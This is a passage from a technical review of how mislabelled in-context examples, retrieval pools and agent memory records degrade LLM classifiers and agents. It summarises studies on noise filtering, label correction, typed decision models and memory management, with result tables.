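A model that ignores the labels in its prompt is safe from wrong ones, but it can't learn a rule that only the labels show. Suppose the ticket router's category list includes "Tier 2" without explaining it, and the company sends all tickets about hail damage there. A model that follows the labels can work out this rule from a few past tickets. It would also learn a clerk's consistent mistake, because the two look the same in the prompt.

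Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, deliberately made models more attentive to labels. They trained Flan-PaLM on prompts from 22 datasets, without instructions and with arbitrary symbols in place of the labels, so that only the examples could reveal the task. They then tested the models on 11 other datasets. In the test with flipped labels, they also flipped the correct answers, so here a higher score means that the model followed the examples more often. The table shows the change in accuracy in points:

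| Model | Flipped labels | Arbitrary labels, with instruction | Ordinary labels, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM-8B | +26.5 | +15.8 | −6.3 |
| Flan-PaLM-62B | +33.7 | +14.4 | +1.2 |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | +34.0 | +9.3 | +2.2 |

The smallest model gained its new ability but did worse on ordinary prompts, perhaps because it had lost some of its knowledge of what the labels mean. The larger models improved in every column. But the ordinary labels in this test were correct, so these figures don't measure how often the models follow accidental errors. A model that has learned to follow flipped labels will probably follow such errors more often too. Even after the training, the models were on average no better than chance at following flipped labels.

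A company can avoid part of this trade-off by writing its rules into the task description. If the description says that hail damage goes to Tier 2, the router doesn't have to learn that rule from the examples, and the description contradicts any example that labels hail damage wrongly.

### Examples of written answers

Wrong examples can do more damage when the model has to write an answer than when it picks a class. In *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-2-7B on six writing tasks and corrupted up to 60% of the answers in the stored examples. One example asks for the smallest unit of an organ, with the answer "Cells". They replaced such answers with either something plausible but wrong ("tissues") or something unrelated ("Earth"). Both times, the model repeated the wrong answer when asked a similar question about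 living things.

The next table gives the scores when the program picked the examples at random:

| Task | All answers correct | 60% plausible but wrong | 60% unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions with a passage (SCIQ) | 68.2 | 49.5 | 28.2 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 56.5 | 42.0 | 26.2 |
| General questions (WebQ) | 20.4 | 13.5 | 4.8 |
| General questions (NQ) | 14.5 | 6.4 | 4.2 |
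| Database queries (GeoQuery) | 28.0 | 26.3 | 14.1 |
| Shell commands (NL2Bash) | 27.9 | 26.3 | 9.0 |

On two classification tasks, by contrast, label noise barely mattered when the examples were picked at random, but it did matter when the program picked the examples most similar to the input. Gao and colleagues used a different model for that comparison, GPT-Neo-2.7B, which may explain some of the difference.

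They don't explain why scores fall more on writing tasks, but the results of Min and colleagues suggest a reason. A wrong class label is one of the allowed answers, so the example still shows what an answer should look like. An unrelated text doesn't, especially since Gao and colleagues took these texts from other tasks, so a question could be followed by a shell command. Plausible wrong answers keep the right form, and on the two code tasks they lowered scores by less than 2 points. Chance also matters, because a model that guesses between two labels is right half the time, while guessing almost never produces the expected answer on a writing task.

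### Filtering, correcting and adjusting attention

Gao and colleagues also propose a way to filter out bad examples by their perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model. For an example of $n$ tokens $z_1, \dots, z_n$, question and answer together, it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(z_i \mid z_1, \dots, z_{i-1})\right).$$

Wrong answers tend to raise it, but so do difficult questions. A hard mathematics problem with the right answer can have a higher perplexity than an everyday question with the wrong one. The method therefore compares each example only with similar ones:

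1. Pick the examples for the prompt in the usual way.
2. For each one, find its four nearest neighbours in the pool.
3. Rank these five by perplexity.
4. If the chosen example is in the worse half, replace it with its nearest neighbour from the better half.

With 60% unrelated answers, this raised the score on SCIQ from 28.2 to 42.0. It hardly changed the score when all answers were correct.

The method assumes that most stored answers are right and that similar examples are about equally difficult for the model. The first assumption is stricter than necessary, since the filter still helped when 60% of the answers were wrong. At that noise level, at least one of five examples is correct 92% of the time if errors are independent ($1 - 0.6^5$). At 90% noise this falls to 41%, and the gain on four of the tasks shrank from about 11 points to less than 1. The filter also helped less against plausible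 errors, which raise perplexity less. A ticket mislabeled as Billing Disputes instead of Billing Inquiries would probably be hard to detect.

Another approach is to correct the labels. In *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, GPT-2 Large, to read ten examples together and rewrite all their labels. They added uniform noise of up to 50% to the labels of three classification datasets. Averaged over the noise levels, correction raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B from 72.0% to 77.2% in judging paraphrases, from 47.2% to 49.5% in grading film reviews on a five-point scale, and from 63.7% to 70.2% in detecting hate speech. Rewriting the labels in smaller groups worked less well, so the correcting model seems to use the other examples as context.

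The correcting model makes mistakes, so correction can add more wrong labels than it removes when a prompt has few errors. At 10% noise, correction lowered the share of correct film review labels from 90% to 67.3%. The method also needs trustworthy labels for 10% of the training data, which is 367 examples in the paraphrase dataset. A developer with that many checked examples can put ten of them in a fixed prompt, so correction makes more sense for a large pool of examples than for a fixed set.

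Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, adjust the model's attention temperature $\tau$ and leave the examples unchanged. Attention determines how much each token draws on the others, and $\tau$ controls how sharply it concentrates on a few of them. This setting is different from the temperature that controls randomness in the output.

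They analyze a simplified model with one attention layer, which has to predict a number from examples that follow a linear formula with random errors. Its expected error has the form

$$G(\tau) = \frac{a}{\tau^2} - \frac{b}{\tau} + c.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best temperature, $\tau = 2a/b$, if $a$ and $b$ are positive. More noise in the examples' answers increases $a$ but not $b$, so the best temperature rises. In this model, a higher temperature reduces the examples' influence on the prediction.

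Demir and Doğan also report improvements for GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B on answering questions with noisy examples. The formula assumes that the noise level is known and that errors average out to zero. If a clerk always confuses the same two categories, the errors don't cancel. Changing the temperature requires access to the model's internals.

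## Classifiers that retrieve examples from a mislabelled pool

A developer can read the 16 examples in a fixed prompt and correct the wrong ones. A pipeline that retrieves examples, like the ticket router, may draw on thousands of stored texts that nobody has checked since a clerk filed them. It also picks examples that resemble the new input, so a mislabelled ticket appears in the prompt just when a similar one arrives. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, Bodner (2026) measured the harm such errors do.

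### Typed decision models

Bodner mainly tested typed decision models, a new kind of model built for classification. They take a text, an instruction and a list of options, each with a name and an optional description, and return a probability for each option. In the ticket router, the options would be the ten teams.

Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, describe how the open versions work. The model reads the whole request once and computes a score $z_i$ for each option, and the scores become probabilities:

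$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The model chooses an option without generating text, so each decision is fast and takes little compute. This also avoids the parsing failures that caused much of the variation in scores between prompt formats in older tests. *Decision Models* (2026) points out that the model can still choose a valid option that is wrong.

The first such model was Jev, which the company TypeSafe released in September 2026. Its internal workings are not public. Bodner screened about 60 techniques on Jev 1.13 and then repeated the most important tests on other models.

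### Retrieval, datasets and statistics

For each new text, Bodner's program builds the request in three steps:

1. Find the 20 most similar texts in the example pool.
2. Keep at most three of them per label, or ten if the question is yes or no.
3. Write each one into the description of the option whose label it carries.

One request in the study came from a bank customer who wrote "Top up on my Google Pay isn't working." All 20 of the nearest texts had the right label, so the request showed three of them. Bodner then sent the same three texts under three different wrong labels:

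| Request | Jev's top option | Probability of the right option |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | Top-up failed (68%) | 30% |
| Three examples, right labels | Apple Pay or Google Pay (99%) | 99% |
| Same examples, wrong labels | Pending top-up (82%) | 1% |

The eight public datasets include questions to a bank, requests to voice assistants, consumer complaints, contract clauses and choices between software tools. Most of the results on wrong labels come from three of them: CLINC150 (requests to an assistant), LEDGAR (contract clauses) and MetaTool (tool choice). Language models wrote four more datasets, which Bodner kept private so that no tested model could have seen them in training.

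Besides Jev 1.13 and 1.14, the study covers two models from Perplexity, one each from OpenAI, Microsoft and Liquid, and the open model Kev-4B. It also includes an ordinary chat model from OpenAI, which Bodner tested on MetaTool by reading the probabilities it assigned to the option letters.

Retrieving examples from a clean pool of about 100 texts per class raised Jev's accuracy on the three main datasets by 7.7 points. Most companies would probably gain less, because these pools held equal numbers of texts from each class. The gain was 1.9 points with contract clauses in their natural proportions. When older complaints served as examples for newer ones, it was 0.05 points in one test and 2.6 in another.

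Bodner resampled whole classes to see how far chance could explain such differences. Texts in one class tend to have the same neighbours and the same likely confusions, so a change that hurts one often hurts the others. A test on 1,500 clauses of 25 types therefore contains less information than a test on 1,500 unrelated cases. The program draws classes at random with replacement, recalculates the average effect, and repeats this thousands of times to get a 90% interval.

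Bodner checked how much this matters by taking real effects and flipping their sign at random for each class, so that the true average was zero. A test at the 5% level should then find an effect 5% of the time. Resampling single items found one 38% to 46% of the time, and resampling classes found one about 9% of the time, which is still somewhat too often.

### The cost of wrong labels in the pool

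Bodner then relabelled part of the pool with either uniform or confusable noise, taking the confusable labels from the three classes whose texts were most similar to the true class. The table shows how many points Jev 1.13 lost compared with a clean pool:

| Wrong labels in the pool | Uniform noise | Confusable noise | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | – | 1.8 | CLINC150, MetaTool |
| 30% | 3.9 | 7.0 | CLINC150, LEDGAR, MetaTool |
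| 50% | 10.2 | 19.3 | CLINC150, MetaTool |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because only the middle one includes LEDGAR. Examples helped less on LEDGAR's long clauses, so wrong examples may also have hurt less there. Without LEDGAR, the 30% figures might have been higher.

With 10% confusable noise, the examples still raised accuracy by 8.1 points over a request without examples. With 30%, the gain was 0.7 points and could have been zero. With 50%, the examples must have lowered accuracy, because a clean pool added about 10 points on those two datasets and the noise took away 19.3. That leaves Jev roughly 9 points below its score with no examples. Uniform noise at 50% only cancels the gain.

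Wrong labels hurt most on texts that were already difficult. With 30% confusable noise, Jev lost 15.5 points on texts where its top probability without examples was between 0.5 and 0.8, and 5.3 points where it was higher.

Confusable noise is worse partly because its wrong labels match each other more often. If two examples from the same class are both mislabelled, their labels match one time in three under confusable noise, compared with one time in 19 under uniform noise with MetaTool's 20 tools. Under confusable noise, the wrong class is also one that is already plausible to the model.

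The limit of three examples per label may add to the damage. Suppose all 20 nearest texts belong to the right class, but six are mislabelled. The request then includes only three of the 14 correctly labelled examples but up to six mislabelled ones, for instance two for each of three rival classes. Doyle's classifier, which shows the five nearest tickets with no such limit, would show one or two mislabelled ones on average. But the limit also keeps any one rival class to three examples.

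Noise usually lowered the other models' scores more. With 30% confusable noise on the same three datasets, six of them lost an average of 12.6 points, with losses from 4.4 to 29.0. Four scored 7.5 to 27.9 points lower than they had with no examples. Noise isn't the only cause, since Perplexity's Decider Flash was already 14.5 points worse with correct examples than with none.

The losses on the private datasets were similar, at 7.8 points for Jev 1.13 and 14.1 on average for the other six, so familiarity with public test questions doesn't explain them. The chat model lost 11.7 points on MetaTool, which suggests the problem isn't specific to typed decision models. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of the first 28 papers on them, warns against crediting the typed interface for accuracy gains unless the study includes an ordinary language model whose option probabilities are read the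 same way.

### Deleting and relabelling examples

A wrong label removes evidence for the right option and adds evidence for another. To separate the two effects, Bodner took 1,057 texts from MASSIVE (requests to a voice assistant), LEDGAR and MetaTool for which the request showed exactly three correctly labelled examples. The program then deleted one, two or three of these examples, gave each a different wrong label, or gave them all the same wrong label. Jev's accuracy in percent was:

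| Examples changed | Deleted | Relabelled to different rivals | Relabelled to one rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| One | 93.5 | 91.1 | – |
| Two | 89.8 | 80.3 | 74.2 |
| Three | 75.9 | 48.3 | 28.1 |

Accuracy falls by 67.2 points when all three retrieved examples have the same wrong label. The table breaks this loss into three parts. Deleting the examples lowers accuracy by 19.4 points because their evidence is lost. Keeping them but giving each a different wrong label lowers it by another 27.6 points because this adds wrong evidence. Giving all three the same wrong label lowers it by a further 20.2 points.

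Averaged over the rows, relabelling to several different rivals lowered the score by 13.1 points more than deleting did, and relabelling to a single rival lowered it by a further 13.2 points. Bodner calls this second gap the one-rival penalty and treats it as a form of majority-label bias, a known tendency of language models to choose the label that appears most often in the prompt.

The last correct example mattered far more than the others. Deleting the second lowered the score by 3.7 points and deleting the third lowered it by 13.9, although no wrong label was present in either case.

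These losses are much larger than a company should expect from a noisy pool, because few requests will have every correct example relabelled. The experiment shows how the damage happens, but the tests with 10% to 50% noise give a better estimate of its size.

On fresh public texts, all six other models also did worse when the wrong labels agreed on one class, by 2.8 to 10.1 points compared with 13.8 for Jev. On private data, five of the six did worse, while Kev-4B did 6.7 points better.

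### Adding prior and evidence

A small calculation shows why it matters whether wrong labels agree. In the formula for typed decision models, the odds between two options depend only on the difference between their scores:

$$\frac{p_i}{p_j} = e^{z_i - z_j}.$$

Suppose the prior odds, without any examples, are 2 to 1 for the right option against each of two rivals, and each example adds 0.5 to the score of the option it is labelled with. This multiplies that option's odds by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. These numbers are invented for illustration.

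One wrong example reduces the lead over its rival to $2/e^{0.5}$, or 1.21 to 1, and the right option still wins. A second example for the same rival makes it $2/e$, or 0.74 to 1, and the rival wins. If the second example goes to the other rival instead, the right option leads both by 1.21 to 1:

| Wrong examples | Right option | Rival A | Rival B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| One for A | 43% | 35% | 22% |
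| One for A, one for B | 38% | 31% | 31% |
| Two for A | 35% | 48% | 17% |

The probability of the right option is nearly the same in the last two rows, but the decision changes only in the last.

The same arithmetic reproduces the order of the experiment's results. Three correct examples raise the correct label's 2-to-1 lead to about 9 to 1, and deleting them returns it to 2 to 1. If each example has a different wrong label, the correct label's lead over each of those labels is 1.21 to 1. If all three have the same wrong label, the ratio falls to 0.45 to 1 and the correct label is behind.

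Bodner fitted a more realistic version to 40,340 of Jev's responses. The score of option $c$ is

$$z_c = a \log p_c + \beta \log\Big(\varepsilon + \sum_{j} e^{\tau(\cos_j - 1)}\Big),$$

where $p_c$ is the option's probability without examples, the sum runs over the examples shown under that option, and $\cos_j$ is the similarity between example $j$ and the new text, with 1 for identical meaning. The fit gave $a = 0.37$, $\beta = 1.92$, $\tau = 13.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0225$.

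With $a$ at 0.37, a prior lead of 2 to 1 counts as only about 1.3 to 1, so the examples outweigh the model's initial preference. For examples with a similarity of 0.9, the formula multiplies an option's odds by about 120 for the first, 3.5 for the second and 2.1 for the third, which explains why losing the last correct example hurts so much. This extra loss is 11.7 points in the fitted model, close to the measured 10.1.

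However, it predicted a one-rival penalty of only 6.7 points, against a measured 13.2. In the formula, each further example for a rival adds less than the one before, but Jev gives these additional examples more weight than the formula does. The model also reproduced the average accuracy for one, two and three wrong labels fairly well, but only because its errors cancelled out; it was off by 14 to 30 points on three of the four datasets in that test. It therefore helps explain the mechanism but is poor at predicting how much accuracy a particular company will lose from the wrong labels in its pool.

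### Old examples and new definitions

Correct written definitions did little to protect a classifier from wrongly labelled examples in a test by Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, studied open language models that sorted political texts using a codebook, a list of categories with a definition for each. In one dataset of reports on political violence in Pakistan, they swapped two common labels in the retrieved examples. Mistral-7B's weighted F1, a score between 0 and 1, fell from 0.77 to 0.46, even though the prompt still contained the correct definitions. With the labels swapped and the definitions removed, it was 0.41.

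The opposite conflict is more likely in practice. When a company reorganizes its teams, someone may update the category list but leave the old tickets under their old labels. Mishra and colleagues moved every definition to a different label and kept the labels of the retrieved examples. Measured against the new definitions, Mistral-7B scored 0.02 to 0.03 on the three datasets, and 0.49 to 0.70 after they relabelled the examples to match. This was an extreme change, and they didn't test isolated wrong labels, but the results suggest that a new category list has little effect until someone relabels the pool.

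Much of the benefit of retrieval came from the labels of the retrieved texts alone. On two datasets, a program that used no language model and simply chose the most common of these labels achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement.

In Bodner's tests, Jev's answers depended on more than the labels of the retrieved examples. When the three nearest examples had wrong labels, Jev lost 41 points on questions from the 20 banking categories it confused most often, while a vote over the same examples lost 76. On financial tweets, Jev lost 12 points and the vote lost 43. The model's own leaning towards a label gives some protection, but checking the pool is still necessary.

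### Checking and dropping labels

Checking a small share of the labels helps little. When Bodner corrected the labels of a random 10% of a pool with 30% confusable noise, Jev regained 0.7 of the 7.0 points it had lost. Checking the 10% of texts that the program retrieved most often regained 1.0 point, but the difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

If a checker doubts a label but can't determine the right one, the text can be left out of the pool. In the experiment with three examples, accuracy is 95.3% if a doubtful example is kept and its label is right, 91.1% if it is kept and its label is wrong, and 93.5% if it is removed. By this rough estimate, removing the example raises expected accuracy only if its label is more than about 43% likely to be wrong. The threshold is lower when another good example can replace it, or when other examples already have the same wrong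 label.

A model can't easily make this judgement by itself. Bodner dropped every text whose label differed from the answer Jev gave without examples. When 30% of the pool's labels were wrong, accuracy on the banking questions was 80.0% with this filter and 80.2% without it. On the tweets, it was 73.5% with the filter and 74.1% without it. A likely reason is that Jev got only about 70% of those banking questions right without examples, so it would also reject roughly 30% of the correct labels, in the kinds of question where it most needs help.

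A different approach changes which examples the program retrieves. In *Learn to Select*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier to estimate how likely each label is for a given text. Their method finds 30 similar texts, then prefers the ones whose estimated label probabilities match the new text's. On seven tasks, it raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 81.6% with similarity alone to 84.0%. It also did better than the other selection methods when the researchers reversed the labels in the examples.

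This is less certain to help with a mislabelled pool. The ranking uses each example's text and ignores its stored label, so it can't detect wrong labels. The small classifier also learns from labelled texts, and if they come from the same pool, it will learn some of the same errors.

### Where the examples go

Bodner's program normally writes examples into the option descriptions, but they can also go into a separate block after the instruction. The two placements worked about equally well on Jev when the labels were correct, but with wrong labels the one-rival penalty was 13.2 points when the examples were in the descriptions and 6.8 points when they were in the block.

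The difference remained when the descriptions were the same length in both versions and when the block named each label only once, but it was small on MetaTool. Three of the other six models also had a larger penalty with examples in the descriptions, but two had a smaller one, as did the chat model. Bodner didn't test placement with a noisy pool, so moving the examples to a block is worth trying on Jev but is not an established remedy.

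### Unclear option names

Describing an option helps when its name doesn't make its meaning clear. Bodner invented 24 software tools with names such as "Mossgate Queue", where one word is a made-up brand and the other hints at the function. Adding a one-line description of each tool raised Jev's accuracy by 25.0 points and the other six models' accuracy by 16.8 to 39.8 points. With only the brand word and no description, Jev was right 5.8% of the time.

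Descriptions raised accuracy by 10.7 points on MetaTool, which has two-word names. That gain may be inflated, because the dataset's user requests were generated from the same descriptions. On CLINC150 and LEDGAR, whose names are already clear, descriptions lowered accuracy by 1.0 and 0.4 points. For the ticket router, this suggests describing "Tier 2" but not necessarily "Billing Disputes", unless the company uses that name in an unusual way.

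When a label has an unusual meaning, a model may follow its name and ignore its description. In *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026) swapped the definitions of "yes" and "no" in 1,200 questions. A model that follows definitions would still choose the same definition, and so return the other name. Jev chose a different definition in 32.5% of cases, compared with 2.1% when the options were called 0 and 1. For the open model Laya, the figures were 76.9% and 6.5%.

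Azizi and colleagues traced this effect in open models to how the software writes the request. Laya's software includes both the name and the definition in the model's input, while the software for another model, VON, includes only the definition. Removing the names from Laya's input eliminated the effect, and adding names to VON's input produced it. On routing tasks whose rules were stated only in the definitions, calling the options A and B raised the accuracy of one version of Laya by 15 points.

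Neutral names can lower accuracy, though. Sun and colleagues found that replacing the option names with letters cut Laya's accuracy from 56.4% to 27.8% on questions with three to sixteen options. Bodner found that on Jev, meaningless identifiers scored between zero and 2.3 points below readable names when both had descriptions. Clear names are the better default for a router with ten teams. To check whether the names have too much influence, Azizi and colleagues suggest sending the same request twice with different option names and comparing the probabilities.

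### Polite wording and outdated figures

Uninformative changes of wording had almost no effect. Bodner added lines that gave the model an expert persona, asked politely, or told it in capital letters to think carefully, and in another test sent seven unrelated questions along with the real one. On fresh texts, each of these changed Jev's accuracy by no more than about 0.3 points on average. Personas and politeness also changed accuracy by no more than 2 points on four of seven other models. The result was inconclusive for two others, including OpenAI's, where politeness lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, and the seventh model failed its pilot test.

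These tests did not vary the prompt format or the order of the options, so they don't contradict the differences between formats found on older models. Wording can still matter. Bodner cites an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which rewording the rule for a ticket's priority changed Jev's results by 24 points. Unlike a polite phrase, a rule specifies how the model should decide.

False statements in the instruction can do as much harm as wrong labels. Bodner gave Jev last year's share of complaints in each category and had it classify this year's complaints. Credit reporting had fallen from about three quarters of all complaints to 3%, and accuracy was 11.5 points lower than with the true shares. The evidence is weaker than for wrong labels because the test had only eight categories. The other six models also did worse on average, but none of their losses was statistically significant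 after correction for the number of tests. Shares estimated from 100 recent labelled complaints worked about as well as the true ones.

### Where models disagreed

Wrong labels harmed the models more consistently than correct ones helped them. Retrieved examples clearly helped four of the six other models on the fresh public texts and three on the private ones. On a private set of Scottish lease clauses, Decider Flash scored 98.9% without examples and 28.0% with three correctly labelled ones. It scored 96.9% when the same examples had wrong labels, so it seemed to avoid whichever option the examples supported. Bodner has no explanation for this. On another private set, Liquid's model fell from 90.6% to 53.2% when it received the nearest examples.

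Versions of the same model can differ too. Jev 1.14 lost 3.7 points more than Jev 1.13 when all three examples had wrong labels, although the two lost nearly the same amount when the pool had 30% noise.

The study has some limits. One person designed it and chose the tests according to what mattered on Jev, and AI agents ran the analyses. All the noise was artificial. Real clerks' errors may be more consistent than random draws from three similar classes, and the one-rival results suggest that more consistent errors would be worse.

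Bodner therefore recommends that each team test its own pool by changing 30% of the labels to similar classes and checking whether requests with retrieved examples still outperform requests without examples. A test on 100 to 200 held-out texts identified the better of two designs 79% to 97% of the time when the difference was large, but only 56% to 64% of the time when it was small. A test this size can show that a pool does serious harm, but it is too small to choose reliably between two similar ways of cleaning the pool.

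## Agents that reuse faulty records of their own past work

The ticket router's pool contains examples that people labelled. Many agents fill their own. After each task, the software saves a record of what the agent did, and it later retrieves records of similar tasks as examples. These records are the agent's memory, and they feed a loop:

1. A new task arrives, and the software retrieves the records of the most similar past tasks.
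2. The model reads them as solved examples and does the task.
3. The software decides whether to store the new run.
4. A stored run can serve as an example for later tasks.

Suppose an agent at the insurance company closes a refund request without paying the refund, and the software stores the run as a success. When a similar request arrives, the agent may copy that run, which adds a second bad record and makes the agent more likely to retrieve one for the third request. The number of wrong labels can therefore grow with use, unlike in a fixed pool. A run may also contain a flaw that did no harm the first time but could when it is reused, such as a script that stops after 130 contacts.

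### Storing every run or only the good ones

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested three agents built on GPT-4o-mini:

- EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records (2,392 tasks, with four retrieved examples each).
- AgentDriver predicts the path a car should take (2,000 tasks, one example each).
- CIC-IoT Agent identifies the type of attack in network traffic (1,200 tasks, three examples each).

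Each agent started with 100 or 180 records. The researchers then compared four rules for adding new ones. The strictest rule compared each result with the known right answer, as a stand-in for a careful human reviewer. The table shows the percentage of tasks done successfully:

| Runs added to memory | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| All | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
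| Those an LLM approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Those that matched the right answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing every record of past work led to lower scores than keeping a fixed memory, though the difference was negligible for the third agent. Storing only the records an LLM approved nearly doubled EHRAgent's score but left AgentDriver's score lower than with a fixed memory.

EHRAgent benefited from storing only approved runs, which is surprising because approval meant only that the agent had signaled it was finished. About 1,780 runs passed this check, but the agent solved only about 750 tasks, so more than half of the approved runs must have been wrong. A larger store is more likely to contain a close match for a new task, which probably made up for many of the errors. When EHRAgent stored every run, about 87% of the new records were failures and the benefit disappeared.

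Xiong and colleagues attribute the damage to copying. The more a retrieved task resembled the new one, the more the agent's output resembled the retrieved output. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both showed this pattern. These comparisons mostly use running averages, which can rise together as the agent's memory fills up, so they may exaggerate the relationship.

A more direct test measured how much the errors in the records hurt performance. AgentDriver retrieved the same examples as before, but with the correct path in place of the one it had stored. It performed better with these error-free records from the start. The gap widened over time when the agent stored all runs or only those an LLM approved. Under the strict rule, the gap gradually closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own records. Errors also did harm without a feedback loop. When the researchers added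 noise to a fixed memory, performance fell quickly within 500 tasks.

### Deleting records by usefulness

A bad record may show itself through the tasks that use it. Let $u_i$ be 1 if the agent succeeded the $i$-th time it used a record and 0 if it failed. After the software has retrieved the record a minimum number of times $m$ (about five in these experiments), it deletes the record if

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \le \beta,$$

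where $\beta$ is a chosen threshold. AgentDriver used the average error of its predicted paths instead of a simple success or failure.

The result depended on who judged success. The table shows the change in points compared with no deletion, using the same judge for adding and deleting records:

| Judge of success | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the right answer | +3.8 | +0.9 | +4.3 |
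| LLM | +0.7 | −3.0 | −7.6 |

The deletion rule helps when the judge is good, even though every added run has already passed a check, because a correct run can still be a bad example. The deleted records had been retrieved for tasks that looked similar to the recorded ones but needed a different solution. When the judge is poor, the rule deletes good records and keeps bad ones.

Deleting records that the agent had rarely or never retrieved over the last 200 or 300 tasks was safer. It made the stores 60% to 85% smaller and never lowered performance by more than 1.5 points. This keeps a store manageable but doesn't target faulty records, since an agent may retrieve a faulty record often.

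### A wrong record compared with a missing one

An agent's memory may also contain facts about its surroundings, such as whether a branch of a software project is protected against overwriting. Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *StateWise*, tested what one wrong fact does. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 150 coding tasks, changing a single record and keeping everything else the same:

| Target record | Correct and safe outcome (%) | Unsafe action (%) |
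|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7 | 0.0 |
| Corrupted | 38.7 | 42.7 |
| Removed | 45.3 | 9.3 |

Removing the record reduced correct outcomes by 35.4 points, and replacing it with a wrong one reduced them by only 6.6 more. Most of the loss therefore came from not having the right information. However, unsafe actions were more than four times as common with a wrong record as with none. In one example, the record stated that a branch was unprotected, although it had since become protected, and the agent proposed to overwrite the branch.

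In Bodner's experiment with three retrieved examples, mislabelling them did much more harm than deleting them. The classifiers in that experiment could often choose the right label without examples, but many of these coding tasks depended on the missing fact.

Peng and colleagues looked for such failures in 100 real sessions from SWE-chat, the collection used in the study of short coding requests. A model flagged 60 possible cases in which an agent kept relying on outdated information, and 40 remained after a check of the cited messages and their order. They describe these 40 cases as candidates, so the true count may differ.

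Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *MemDoctor*, followed errors from memory to answer in a chat assistant that stores notes on text and images from earlier conversations. They chose questions that the assistant had answered correctly, altered the relevant record, let the software process the rest of the conversation, and asked again. In a control run they only reordered the record's sentences, to separate the effect of the error from random variation. For irrelevant material, they instead added two records that resembled the question and compared them with two that didn't:

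| Injected error | Cases | Wrong answers (%) | Wrong answers in the control (%) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | 133 | 45 | 2 | +43 |
| Missing fact | 130 | 28 | 3 | +25 |
| Similar but irrelevant records | 320 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

When a record was altered to contain a wrong value, 97% of the wrong answers quoted that record as evidence, so citing a source may not make an answer more reliable. Wrong values raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when nothing else in memory supported the right answer, but by 10 points when another record or a stored image did.

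The failure rate was 8% both with irrelevant records that resembled the question and in the control, which also added two records. The zero difference shows that resembling the question didn't make irrelevant records more harmful. It doesn't show that adding records is harmless, and the 8% rate was higher than in the other controls.

### Successful runs that are out of date

An accurate record of a successful run can still mislead an agent. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents records of successful runs in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, but the records used an older form of some commands. Qwen2.5-14B completed 72.4% of 134 tasks without retrieved records and only 20.1% with them. For the larger Qwen2.5-72B, the rate fell from 87.3% to 69.4%.

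Cutting the records from about 15,000 tokens per task to about 2,000 raised the smaller model's score by only 3 points, so their length was not the main cause. Translating the old commands changed 19 of 877 lines and raised the score to 82.1%, above the score without records. Records with current commands also raised it, to 79.9%. A company that changes a tool's commands may therefore be able to repair its old records with a simple search and replace.

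Guidance can also be incomplete or come from a different situation. Fu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested agents with such guidance in *Beyond Blind Following*. Their benchmark, MIRAGE, covers navigation, cooking, games and web tasks, and varies both the environment and the quality of the manuals, demonstrations or past experience given to the agent. They report critical failures by the agents.

### Errors written into general rules

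Besides reusing records unchanged, many systems have a model derive general rules from past runs. These rules are shorter than the records and easier to apply to new tasks, but an error in a record can persist in them too.

For example, the insurance company's agent might correctly close a refund request after one reply because the customer has withdrawn it. A model summarises the run as "close refund requests after one reply". The agent follows this rule on ten other requests, and the software stores those runs. Someone later deletes the rule, but the ten runs remain. When the model next looks for patterns in the store, it finds ten requests closed after one reply and writes the same rule again.

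Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. If an agent only reuses a bad record, deleting the record ends its direct influence. But if the agent has already produced runs under a bad rule, a model can use those runs to write the rule again after it is deleted.

They compared ways of using memory with three open models on ALFWorld, WebShop (online shopping) and ScienceWorld (simple science experiments). Each agent updated its memory over ten rounds and then attempted tasks it hadn't seen. The averages over the nine combinations of model and benchmark were:

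| What the agent keeps | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the ReAct baseline) | 40.6 |
| Rules | 49.0 |
| Raw runs and rules | 49.3 |
| Raw runs | 53.5 |
| Raw runs, with temporary rules for each task | 59.9 |

On average, every kind of memory was better than none. But adding stored rules to raw runs lowered the average score by about 4 points, with lower scores in seven of the nine combinations.

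The best method in the table keeps the raw runs and their outcomes. For each new task, it uses past outcomes to decide whether to show the model a few runs directly or have the model write guidance from them. It discards the guidance afterwards. The method also used the fewest model calls on average, partly because some tasks took fewer steps.

In a closer comparison, the only difference was whether the agent discarded its guidance or stored it. Storing it lowered Llama-4-Scout's score on ALFWorld from 54.7% to 26.7%, slightly below its score with no memory at all. It also lowered the scores of the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, by 3.3 points on ALFWorld and 6.7 on WebShop.

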